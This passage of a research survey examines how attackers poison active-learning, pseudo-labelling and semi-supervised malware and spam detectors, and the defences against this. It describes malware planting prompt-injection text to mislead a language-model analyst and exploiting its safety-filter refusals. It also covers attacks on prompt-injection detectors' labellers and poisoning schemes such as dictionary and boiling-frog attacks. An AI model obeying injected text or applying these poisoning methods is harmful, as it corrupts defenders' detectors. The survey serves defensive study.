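Their own defence doesn't need a clean set. Planted files in these attacks all have benign labels, so the defence searches for them only among the benign examples. It groups these examples by their most important features and repeatedly scores the groups to isolate suspicious ones. This reduced attack success by up to 90%, even when attackers had planted as much as 5% of the training data.

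Searching only the benign examples reduces the conflict with novelty, because the detector keeps every label for a new malware family. Any examples it loses would be unusual benign software, which could lead to more false alarms. The method may still be hard to use with a small labelling budget, because a few planted files in each batch may not form a group large enough to find.

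## Can automatic labels replace reviewers without opening new gaps?

Automatic labels can do part of the reviewers' work, but they also give attackers new things to exploit. Antivirus consensus labels already have this problem, because an attacker can make engines flag harmless apps. Newer methods let the detector label files itself, reduce the number of new labels it needs, or use a language model as the analyst.

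### Detectors that label their own training data

Training on pseudo-labels, the detector's own confident verdicts, costs almost nothing and involves no label delay. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, designed a version for malware that updates the detector once a month:

1. The detector scores the month's unlabelled files.
2. It keeps a verdict as a pseudo-label if its confidence is above a threshold, which differs for malicious and benign verdicts.
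3. It makes altered copies of the files by swapping in feature values from other files of the same class. It keeps a copy only if its verdict on the copy matches the label.
4. It blends pairs of files and their labels, which makes the detector less overconfident.
5. It retrains on the original labelled files and everything produced in steps 2 to 4.

Each threshold moves with the detector's confidence:

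new threshold = λ × average confidence in that verdict this month + (1 − λ) × base threshold

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the base threshold for malware is 0.70. If unfamiliar malware lowers the average confidence in malicious verdicts to 0.60, the threshold drops to 0.65, so the detector can still learn from some of the new files.

The best base thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for benign verdicts but only 0.63 to 0.70 for malicious ones. A benign verdict needs stronger evidence because malware often imitates harmless software, while developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware.

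The table shows results for boosted decision trees. The AndroZoo and APIGraph collections are the ones Chen and colleagues used, without the duplicates.

| Collection | Test period | F1, never retrained | F1, pseudo-labels | F1, correct label for every file | Malware missed, never retrained | Malware missed, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo sample | 2020–2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 56.6% |
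| APIGraph | 2013–2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% | 42.7% | 22.2% |
| BODMAS, Windows files | 2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| EMBER, Windows files | 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| PDF files | Six weeks in 2012 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Pseudo-labels helped most on the Android collections, where the original detector had become badly outdated. On APIGraph, they halved the share of missed malware but more than doubled the false-positive rate, from 0.97% to 2.26%. The threshold for labeling an app malicious was low, so many harmless apps were mislabeled as malware. This got worse over time, especially after four years.

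A few human labels helped more. When experts labeled 50 randomly chosen apps a month, with no pseudo-labels, the same type of classifier scored 62.5% on the AndroZoo sample and 79.2% on APIGraph. When they labeled the 50 most uncertain apps instead, it scored 81.3% and 88.7%. Adding pseudo-labels to those 50 expert labels raised the scores only to 81.7% and 89.4%. On APIGraph, the pseudo-labels reduced the share of malware missed from 16% to 10% but doubled the number of benign apps wrongly flagged.

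### How a detector poisons itself

Automatic labels can corrupt a detector's training data even without an attacker, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. Suppose a new malware family has 100 files, and the detector is more than 97% confident that 30 of them are benign. Those 30 enter the training data labeled as benign. Retraining on them makes the detector more confident that the other 70 are benign, so some of those pass the threshold the next month.

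In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) found it in DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself with pseudo-labels. DroidEvolver had done well in its original tests, but those tests were biased, for example by an unrealistic ratio of malware to benign apps. Once Kan and colleagues removed the biases, its performance quickly fell.

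They built a sturdier version, DroidEvolver++, but it has not solved the problem. *MORPH* (2024) found that DroidEvolver++ had a 2.65% lower F1 score with its updates than without them. In tests by Alam and colleagues, DroidEvolver++ scored 77% on EMBER, while three ordinary classifiers that were never retrained scored 86% to 92%. Another self-updating method, adaptive random forest, ended up flagging 92% of EMBER's benign files. On the PDF collection, it instead missed 80% of malware.

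An attacker could start the process deliberately. If the detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.02, uncertainty sampling leaves the file unlabelled, but pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold of 0.97 adds it to the training data as harmless. The attacker can therefore poison the detector just by submitting files that it misclassifies as harmless with high enough confidence.

Under the p − y rule for logistic regression, a malicious file with a score of 0.02 and a benign pseudo-label moves the weights 0.02 units in the wrong direction at the first step. The correct label would move them 0.98 units in the right direction, so one expert label can cancel about 49 wrong pseudo-labels on similar files. This may help explain why *MORPH* found that active learning can reduce self-poisoning. But an expert would label such a file only if a random audit or a drift detector selected it.

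A wrong malicious label does more damage than a wrong benign one. A harmless app with a score of 0.70 and a malicious pseudo-label moves the weights by 0.30 units, 15 times as far as the file with a score of 0.02. An attacker who wanted a competitor's app blocked could submit lookalikes with enough suspicious features to pass the lower threshold, and would not need to fool any antivirus engine. Nobody has tested this attack against *ADAPT*, and Alam and colleagues describe defending pseudo-labels against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

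### Leading a model to the wrong label

Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one, and the most accurate methods train on their own guesses for the unlabelled items. Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can control which label a model guesses.

The attacker chooses a target image and the wrong class it should get, then plants a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a labelled member of that class into the target. The model labels the first images in the series correctly. As its confidence in those labels grows, it gives the same label to neighbouring images, until the label reaches the target. Planting a single image near the boundary doesn't work, because the model predicts its class correctly.

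The attack succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker planted 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. Comparable clean-label attacks on fully labelled training data needed to plant about 1%. The model remained as accurate as before on everything else, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

In one comparison, the three most accurate training methods were also the easiest to attack. The attack worked on them more than 80% of the time but rarely worked on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Methods that learn more from unlabelled data are also more affected by any examples an attacker adds to it.

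Extra human labels protected some methods but not others. The table shows how many of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded when the attacker planted 0.1% of the unlabelled data.

| Training method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Each result comes from only eight attempts, so small differences mean little, but FixMatch clearly remained vulnerable with 100 times as many labels. Carlini assumed that the attacker knew at least one labelled image. An attacker without that knowledge had to plant about 1% of the data. The model then misclassified the target in every trial, but gave it the attacker's chosen label roughly half the time. Carlini developed a defence that separates planted images from clean ones by monitoring the model during training.

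The experiments used only images, which are easy to blend. A malware writer would need a series of working programs, each slightly different from the last, and might make one by adding harmless code a little at a time. It would be easy to get the series into the pool if the defender collects recent files from platforms where anyone can upload, as Yang and colleagues assume in their attacks on drift detectors. *CITADEL*, the system by Haque and colleagues that combines reviews with pseudo-labels, would be a good one to test against this attack.

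Reviewers in an active learning system might stop an attack that plants a series of files running from harmless software to malware. The series has to cross the decision boundary somewhere, so uncertainty sampling would probably select some of the planted files. Reviewers who label those files correctly could keep the wrong label from spreading further, a check that a system without reviewers lacks.

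### Learning what old and new malware share

Domain adaptation keeps the human labels but tries to get more out of each one. In AdvDA, the method that Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, developed, three neural networks train together:

- A feature extractor turns each program into a list of numbers.
- A classifier uses the numbers to decide whether the program is malicious.
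- A discriminator uses the same numbers to guess whether the program is old or new.

The extractor learns to produce features that are useful to the classifier but don't let the discriminator predict a file's age. Suppose most old malware was compressed with one particular tool and new malware isn't. Traces of the tool help the classifier with old files, but they also indicate a file's age, so the extractor learns to leave them out. The remaining features should work for both old and new malware.

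Training minimises

error on old files + λ₁ × error on newly labelled files + λ₂ × D

where D is larger when the discriminator can tell old files from new ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Windows malware from 2024. With 200 new labels a month, it was as accurate as if reviewers had labelled 75% of the month's malware, more than 1,000 files. A detector that simply continued training on the new labels needed 500 a month to match that accuracy. At the 87 seconds per file that Aonzo and colleagues measured, needing 300 fewer labels would save an expert about seven hours a month.

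*LFreeDA* (2025) uses domain adaptation to produce pseudo-labels, so the update needs no new human labels. It also avoids repeated rounds of self-training, in which early mistakes could build up.

### Can such a detector withstand attack?

Two of AdvDA's developers and a colleague tested it against attackers in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*. They used Windows malware from March to December 2024, when 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before. Each month they gave the detector new labels for 500 randomly chosen samples and tested it on the following month's malware. With fewer labels, the detector became unusable at low false-positive rates. Li and colleagues measured the saving they reported by accuracy, so it may be smaller for a company that can tolerate few false alarms.

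This version of AdvDA turns each program into an image, and the study tested it against two kinds of attacker. The first knows everything about the detector and slightly changes every pixel of the image. This attack changes only the image, so a working program with those pixels may not exist. The second sees only the detector's confidence scores and rearranges the code of real programs without changing what they do.

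To harden the detector, the researchers continued training it on attacked files. The table shows the share of previously detected malware that got through after each attack, averaged over five months and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Detector | Larger pixel changes | Rearranged code | Unaltered malware detected | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
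| Hardened against small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Hardened against larger pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Hardened against rearranged code, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Hardened against rearranged code, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 hours |

Hardening against small pixel changes cut the success rate of attacks that used them from 100% to 3.2%, but attacks that used larger changes still succeeded three times out of four. Hardening against one type of attack gave little or no protection against the other.

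The detector with the lowest attack success rate in the table is too inaccurate to use, because it missed 69% of malware before any attack. If rearranging the code worked equally well on all the malware a detector caught, the total share missed under that attack would be about 39% without hardening, 34% with hardening on new malware only, and 70% with hardening on both. These totals are probably too low, because the researchers attacked only malware that all nine detectors in the study had caught, which tends to be the easiest to recognise.

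Even without hardening, AdvDA resisted the code-rearranging attack fairly well. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary detector that reads raw bytes. The researchers suggest that small, local changes have little effect on their image model. If so, the protection may come from the images rather than from domain adaptation. The original AdvDA reads a program's control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which its pieces of code can run. The attack alters that graph, so it might work much better against the original, but the study didn't test this.

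The study also did not test poisoning. Each newly labelled file influences the training twice, through its label and through the comparison of old files with new ones. An attacker whose files made up a large part of the month's 500 labelled files could therefore distort what the detector learns about how files have changed, even if every label were correct.

### A language model as the malware analyst

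A language model can read a report of what a program did on an isolated machine and explain why the program looks malicious. This is much closer to an analyst's work than classifying the program from file features. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs. It recognised 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign programs.

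If 1% of 100,000 files are malicious, those rates would produce 962 correct alarms and about 8,700 false ones. Using the verdicts as training labels would also be risky. In a set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, 4.4% of all labels would be benign files marked malicious. *Trust Under Siege* found that even 1% of such labels noticeably harmed some detectors at low false-positive rates.

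The false alarms had understandable causes. In one case, Gemini classified a harmless program as malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Saul and colleagues had the model write a detection rule for this behaviour and ran the rule on 7,006 benign programs. It flagged 158 of them, or 2.3%, so the behaviour is unusual but not good evidence of malware.

Their system, Trident, is based on this kind of check. The model wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that worked properly and flagged none of the benign programs. They grouped similar rules so several rules for one behaviour count only once. The rules alone label a program malicious if rules from more than six groups match, and benign if none match. Anything in between is uncertain.

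Trident takes a majority vote of the rules, the language model and a conventional classifier that uses features of the file on disk. To save money, it runs the language model only when the rules and the classifier disagree. The first row of the table comes from the 1,000-file test. The other rows show average results on a year of Windows files from 2019 and 2020.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
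|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Conventional classifier, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Conventional classifier, retrained monthly with new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, no new labels | 96.4% | 0.03% |

At Trident's rates, the 100,000 files would produce 964 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. This is strong evidence that a language model can reduce the need for new labels, especially since the study used a preview version that Google withdrew before the research was finished, and newer models may make fewer mistakes on their own.

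The comparison with monthly labels is less demanding than it looks because the retrained classifier received correct labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, rather than for files chosen by uncertainty. Trident also started with more than 11,000 labelled programs, so it replaced only the monthly labels.

Gemini's training data, which ends in January 2025, might have included the test files. To check whether this mattered, Saul and colleagues had a closely related model write rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of another 589 samples from that year, about the same as before, so memory doesn't explain the detection rate. But the check provides little evidence about false alarms, because it included no new benign programs, or about drift, because the rules came from the same year's malware.

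### What malware can hide from a language model or say to it

Trident's rules mostly missed malware whose behaviour reports were nearly empty. Some programs had crashed, and some malware does nothing suspicious when it detects that it is on a test machine. A language model that reads the same report has equally little evidence. The conventional classifier can still flag such a file, but if an attacker also disguised the file's features, the rules and the classifier would agree that it was benign, and Trident wouldn't consult the language model. If the defender used that verdict as a training label, the mistake could spread the way a wrong pseudo-label does.

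Running each program is also slow, sometimes taking five minutes or more. Saul and colleagues therefore expect a company to use other tools for the easy files. Those tools would determine which files reach the language model, so an attacker could try to keep a file from reaching it, just as attackers can keep files from reaching a human reviewer.

Refusals are another weakness. Gemini returned an error on three of the 500 malicious reports because its safety filter blocked the content. Counting refusals as malicious verdicts would have raised the detection rate to 96.8%. A system that counted refusals as benign, or skipped those files, would give malware writers a reason to include content that triggers the filter.

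A malware author can also hide instructions to the model in text it is only meant to analyse, which is a form of prompt injection. The instructions could reach the model because behaviour reports include file names and other text that the author chose. The 2025 malware prototype in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue tried this and failed, but one failure is weak evidence that a more determined attacker would fail too. The Trident experiments didn't test attempts to manipulate the model.

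Trident's design should limit the damage from such text. The rules check for fixed patterns, so they can't follow instructions, and the language model has only one vote. The risk is greater at the beginning, when the model reads malware samples to write the rules, because text in a sample could cause it to write useless ones. Testing the rules on benign programs wouldn't remove rules that miss too much malware, because it only filters out those that flag too many benign programs.

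### Detectors for attacks on language models

Companies now build detectors for prompt injection, and these detectors need labels as much as spam filters do. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's system, which checks the text going into and coming out of customers' language models and blocks attacks. New attack techniques keep appearing, and people can't label all the traffic.

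Cisco's system chooses items for human review much as an active learner does. It favours detections from real customers and prompts with low or borderline confidence scores. It also samples detections and near misses according to their risk, novelty and likely effect on customers. Other labels come from several language models, matches with known attack patterns and the original sources of the data. When analysts find a new technique, the company also generates its own attack examples so it doesn't have to wait for enough real ones.

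Swanda and colleagues warn that labels for harmless prompts must have an error rate below the false-positive rate the company wants. Suppose 10,000 prompts are labeled "harmless", but 100 are attacks. A perfect detector would flag all 100 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. To bring the measured rate down to 0.1%, engineers would have to make the detector miss 90 of the attacks.

A language model that labels these attacks has to read text written to manipulate a model, so an attack that gets past the detector could also mislead the labellers. Several similar models may make the same mistake, just as related antivirus engines do. Because borderline prompts are prioritized for review, anyone with access to a customer's chatbot can also try to fill the review queue. The Cisco researchers give no figures for the accuracy of their combined labels or for attacks on the labelling process.

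People still label some of the data as a check on the automatic labels. If the two sets of labels begin to disagree, the automatic labelling may have become less accurate or the attacks may have changed, and analysts can correct the instructions given to the language models. The check works only for the kinds of prompts that people continue to review.

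## Is active learning more exposed than other ways of training, and what reduces the exposure?

Active learning gives an attacker more influence than random review does with the same labelling budget. It isn't clearly more exposed than training on everything with automatic labels, which is what many detectors would do instead. A model that never retrains keeps attackers out of its training data, but it becomes outdated, and a trick that fools it once will keep working.

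In the earlier flooding example, a pool holds 10,000 honest items, 200 of which look uncertain, and an attacker adds 400 that look equally uncertain. If there are reviewers, they can label 80 items.

| Way of training | What the attacker can influence | Planted items in the new training data | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Only the items it has to classify | 0 | 0% |
| Everything, with automatic labels | The items and often their labels | 400 of 10,400 | 3.8% |
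| Random review | The items, but not which ones reviewers see | 3 of 80 | 3.8% |
| Active learning | The items and which ones reviewers see | 53 of 80 | 66% |

Active learning has by far the highest share of planted items among its newest labels, but training on everything takes in the most planted items. If the detector has 30,000 older labels, planted items would make up 1% of its training data when it trains on everything, 0.18% with active learning and 0.01% with random review. The share among the newest labels still matters, because the latest batch may hold the only examples of a new malware family.

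Attackers can also target the selection rule directly. Zhi and colleagues adjusted planted images so that the model would be uncertain about them, which made active learning more likely to select them. Selecting by uncertainty may also produce classifiers that are easier to evade. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) compared selection rules for models trained to withstand altered inputs. With limited labels, active learning could match the accuracy of a model trained on all the data, but random selection consistently produced the models that best resisted evasion.

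### What drift costs under each regime

Random review is safer, and a test by Minnei and colleagues shows how much accuracy a defender gives up for it. They ran all four regimes on the same files, without an attacker. The table shows average detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, for a random forest on Windows files and a linear support vector machine on Android apps.

| Way of training | Windows | Android |
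|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 56.6% | 74.9% |
| Pseudo-labels for 10% of new files | 52.1% | 73.8% |
| Pseudo-labels for 80% of new files | 48.1% | 73.9% |
| Random review of 1% | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Uncertainty sampling of 1% | 59.4% | 76.0% |
| Random review of 10% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| Uncertainty sampling of 10% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| Correct label for every file | 86.7% | 82.2% |

With a 10% budget, switching from uncertainty sampling to random review would lower detection by about six points. With a 1% budget on Windows files, random review is both safer and more accurate than uncertainty sampling. On Android, random review with a 1% budget did slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged.

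Pseudo-labels did worse than no retraining on both collections, even though nobody was trying to corrupt them. Alam and colleagues got better results with *ADAPT*, perhaps because it adjusts its confidence thresholds as malware changes. Antivirus labels also let a detector train on everything. In a 2015 simulation by Brad Miller's team, a detector that relied on them caught 72% of malware, compared with 89% when reviewers also labelled 80 files a day.

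### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Attackers can poison a detector that has no selection step. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, learns a spam score for each word in its training mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it assuming that an organisation retrains it regularly, for instance weekly, on all incoming mail.

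In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with words that people use in ordinary mail. The messages enter training correctly labeled as spam, so this is clean-label poisoning. Retraining raises the spam score of every word in them, so the filter starts to misfile legitimate mail that contains those words.

Leaving aside an adjustment for words with few examples, a word's spam score is

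s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds 101 dictionary messages, or 1% of the total.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
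| Common | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The attack hardly changes the scores of common words, but an uncommon word that used to indicate legitimate mail now indicates spam. With 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, the attack made SpamBayes misfile 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker supplied 1% of the training messages. But the attack messages were so long that, when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together.

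A focused attack aims at one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. With 300 attack messages sent to a mailbox of 5,000 messages, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of targets.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each candidate message, it trains a small filter on 20 messages, once with the candidate and once without, compares the two filters on 50 others, and repeats this five times with different messages. Averaged over the five runs, each dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while each ordinary spam message added at most 4.4 such errors. A cut-off between those values caught every dictionary message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

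The defence failed against the focused attack. That attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet, so testing on old mail doesn't reveal the damage. A second defence, which reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining, kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but left almost all spam marked "unsure".

It is hard to say how often spammers have tried this. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces several real emails that resemble dictionary or focused attacks. They advertise nothing, and most are full of rare words. They're suspicious, but they don't show what the senders wanted.

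Active learning might not have protected SpamBayes. A message with thousands of words contains strong evidence both that it is spam and that it isn't. The filter's formula turns that into a score near 0.5, so uncertainty sampling would probably select the message. The reviewer would correctly mark it as spam, and training on that label does the harm.

### Poisoning without labels

Retraining also exposes detectors that use no labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on a monitor that learns the normal pattern of network traffic and flags large departures from it. Before flooding a route, the attacker sends extra traffic along it. The monitor learns that traffic on this route varies a lot, so the real flood stands out less.

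In a gradual version, known as boiling frog poisoning, the attacker increases the extra traffic by 1% to 15% a week. Faster increases made the monitor miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

Better training methods can reduce this exposure. Nelson also tested a monitor called Antidote, which learns the normal traffic pattern in a way that is less affected by extreme values. It performed about as well as the original monitor on clean traffic. When the attacker added 10% extra traffic, Antidote got only slightly worse, while the original got much worse.

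### What a reviewer may notice

Active learning tends to show strange items to a person, whereas automatic training uses them without anyone looking. A reviewer who opens a message made of 90,000 unrelated words can see that something is wrong, leave it out of training and search for others like it. Nelson and colleagues left human inspection of the training mail out of their analysis, so their results aren't evidence that reviewers would miss such messages.

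There is some evidence that this works. In the phishing study that NIST cites, researchers found evasion attempts among the samples the detector had marked as uncertain. In the Android tests by Herzog and colleagues, several detectors learned to recognise the disguise after training on correct labels for some of the altered apps.

Selection can also be a second obstacle for the attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot found that changing malware to fool the classifier may make it look more unfamiliar to a drift detector.

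But people notice only what looks odd. The paid workers who labelled the Double-Cross images gave nearly all the planted images the label the attacker wanted. Human review therefore helps most against crude attacks and altered malware, and least against a backdoor pattern in an otherwise ordinary item.

### An active method that withstood a dishonest labeller

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) reports a result that seems to favour active learning strongly. The task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in small photographs, with up to 3,000 training images. Eleven simulated labellers made honest mistakes 5% of the time, and one of them deliberately labelled aeroplanes as frogs.

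Their system works in rounds:

1. It sorts the unlabelled images into groups and picks those in each group that differ most from the images it already has labels for.
2. Labellers label them, and the system adds slightly altered copies with the same labels, which costs no extra reviews.
3. It retrains and tests the new classifier on a trusted set of images that the attacker doesn't know.
4. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, three other labellers relabel the newest images. The system discards any image on which they disagree. If all three contradict the original labeller, it trusts that person less from then on.

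The system reached 89% accuracy with about a third of the images, matching a classifier trained on all 3,000. Random selection reached about 50%, no better than chance. When nobody was dishonest, the system needed 572 labels on average to reach 89%, compared with 1,186 for random selection.

The comparison doesn't show that choosing the images made the difference under attack, because the random version also lacked the trusted test set and second opinions, which are designed to catch a dishonest labeller. A fairer test would give random selection the same checks. The size of the collapse is also puzzling, because if the eleven labellers shared the work equally, the dishonest one would have mislabelled only about one aeroplane in eleven, or some 5% of all images.

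Malware research doesn't appear to include a comparable test. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* observes that methods for continually updating malware detectors don't account for adversaries at all. The closest evidence on bad labelling comes from the 2015 simulation, but its reviewers made mistakes at random, whereas a dishonest reviewer would choose which files to mislabel.

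### When a reviewer lies selectively

The check that Lin and colleagues designed starts only when overall accuracy falls. Suppose a reviewer labels everything honestly except one malware family, which makes up 1% of all malware. Even if the detector then misses every sample of that family, its detection rate drops by one percentage point, which may be too little to trigger relabelling. Reject On Negative Impact has the same weakness against focused attacks.

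A defender can test reviewers by hiding items with known labels in each reviewer's queue. If a reviewer sees 80 malicious files a day and four of them are tests, the tests use 5% of the budget. One test file in 100 would belong to the targeted family, so the reviewer would see a test from that family about every 25 days. The defender could find a careless reviewer much sooner, because careless mistakes occur in every family.

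Little research has addressed this problem. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) point out in *Corruption Robust Active Learning* that earlier methods for crowds of mixed quality mostly assume bad labellers make random errors rather than act as adversaries.

### Safeguards for the whole system, and what they cost

Mixed selection, random audits and filters for odd items each protect one step of the active learning loop. A defender can also limit how much any one person or account affects the result, and make bad updates reversible.

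**Limits per source** cap how many labels any one sender or uploader can receive. With a cap of five out of the day's 80 labels, an attacker with one account in the flooding example gets five labels instead of 53, and needs 11 accounts to get 53 again. The cap adds no delay and sacrifices little, since the sixth label for one bulk mailing rarely teaches much. It works only if new accounts are hard to get. Spammers have had millions of them, so it helps to apply the cap to something more expensive, such as a long-established domain or a developer's signing certificate.

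Several people can review each item, but with three reviewers per item, 80 reviews cover only about 27 items. The benefit also depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Experts in the malware game run by Aonzo and colleagues were right 80% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 90% of the time if their errors were unrelated. But on a few files, more than 60% of the experts were wrong. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of getting a file right, a majority of three has only a 35% chance, so voting produces a less reliable label than a single reviewer would.

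Having three reviewers vote on each item protects better against dishonest reviewers than against items that are hard to label. If a tenth of all reviewers work for the attacker and the system assigns reviewers at random, the attacker's reviewers would form a majority on fewer than 3% of items. Requiring all three to agree is stricter, but the system would then discard every item on which they disagree. Lin and colleagues cite a human accuracy of about 94% on their kind of image, and at that rate three independent labellers would disagree on 17% of images. With experts who are right 80% of the time, they would disagree on 48%. It makes more sense to reserve second opinions for labels that matter more, such as "benign" verdicts on suspicious files.

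Waiting before training on new items gives antivirus engines time to correct wrong verdicts and gives the defender time to notice a burst of near-copies. But it also delays labels, and in the 2015 malware tests a one-week delay lowered the detection rate from 92% to 84%. For phishing, even a one-day delay is longer than the average campaign, which Oest and colleagues measured at 21 hours.

A defender can reduce that drawback by blocking an item as soon as it is labelled malicious and delaying only the label's use in training. The detector would still be slower to recognise new variants.

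**Testing each new model on trusted data.** Before releasing a retrained model, the defender runs it on files whose labels are certain. Most of the work is in collecting those files. At 87 seconds a file, the average in the game, an expert would need 24 hours to check 1,000 malicious files and 30 working days to check 10,000 benign ones. A defender with a strict limit on false positives needs 10,000 benign files because, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 would produce only one false positive on average, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled.

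The set also has to contain whatever the attacker is targeting. If one family makes up 1% of malware, a set with 1,000 malicious files would include about ten from that family. That is enough to show that the model now misses all of them, but only if someone checks the results by family. The set needs regular updates to cover new families, and each update gives the attacker another chance to get something into it.

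If a new model fails the test, the defender can roll back to the previous one, but the detector then loses everything it has learned since. On the Windows data of Saul and colleagues, the F1 score of a classifier that was never updated fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over a year, so going back one month would lower the score by about 0.005 if the decline was steady. The drop would be far larger if the discarded month contained the first labels for a major new malware family.

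Returning to an old model isn't enough if the planted items stay in the training data, because the next model will be trained on them again. The defender needs a record of where each item came from, who labelled it and which models were trained on it. The defender also has reason to compare each new model with one from several months ago as well as with the last one, because each step of boiling frog poisoning may look harmless.

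### What the mathematics can guarantee

The case for the safeguards is based on judgement and experiment. There are proofs in learning theory that an attacker can do only limited damage, but their assumptions often don't hold for security data.

Chen, Du and Jamieson studied attackers who corrupt labels. The standard method they started from keeps a list of candidate rules for separating the classes. When an item arrives, the method obtains a label only if the remaining candidates classify it differently. It periodically removes candidates that have made clearly more mistakes than the best one.

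An attacker who corrupts the first few labels can make the active learning method discard the best rule. Even if all later labels are correct, the method can't restore that rule, and it no longer requests labels for many of the items that would reveal the mistake. Ordinary training on all labels recovers because thousands of correct labels outweigh a few early incorrect ones.

The improved method never eliminates a candidate rule. If a rule looks bad, the method becomes less likely to request labels for items on which only that rule disagrees, but the chance never falls to zero, so uncorrupted labels can still restore a good rule. The next table compares the bounds, omitting constants and some slowly growing factors. Here n is the number of items, C is the total amount of corruption, R is the error of the best possible rule and ε is the extra error that the defender accepts.

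| | Error beyond the best rule | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on every label | ε + R × C/n | n |
| Corruption-robust active learning | ε + C/n | R² × n + log n + C |

Suppose there are 100,000 items and 1,000 units of corruption, and the best rule is wrong 2% of the time. Corruption then adds 0.02 percentage points of error when training uses every label, and 1 percentage point with active learning. But active learning needs about 1,050 labels instead of 100,000. These figures omit constants that can be large, so they illustrate the trade-off but are no use for planning a budget.

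The bound for active learning is 50 times worse in this example, which fits the idea that selective labelling is more exposed. But it is only an upper limit, and Chen, Du and Jamieson argue that the two bounds are close in many cases. If corruption never exceeds a small share of any training period, the active bound improves to match the other bound. The danger is corruption concentrated early in training, so a defender with few trusted reviewers should use them on the first labels.

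The proof assumes that items come from an unchanging source that the attacker can't influence. Concept drift violates this assumption, and so does anyone who adds items to the pool. Another problem is that the theory measures corruption at each moment by the worst distortion of any possible item's label. A spammer whose accounts always vote for one mailing would count as corruption at every moment, so C would equal n and the guarantee would be empty, even if that mailing were a tiny part of all mail.

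### Guarantees when the attacker writes items too

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) assumes that an attacker supplies a share of the items, with any features and labels. Its method looks for a straight boundary in stages. Each stage concentrates on a narrow band of items around the current boundary, gives less weight to outliers there and finds a better boundary. With each stage, the band shrinks and the error falls by a constant factor.

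The method can reach a target error ε as long as the attacker's share of the items stays below a fixed multiple of ε. No method could tolerate a much larger share, because Kearns and Li had already shown that reaching error ε is impossible when the share is above ε / (1 + ε), which is just under 1% of the items for a target error of 1%. The number of labels the method needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε), far more slowly than is possible without active selection.

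The attacker's share has to be so small because the band is narrow. If the band contains 2% of honest items, and the attacker supplies 1% of all items and puts every one of them in the band, about a third of the items there are the attacker's. This is the flooding problem again, and the proof holds only because it limits how much the attacker can send.

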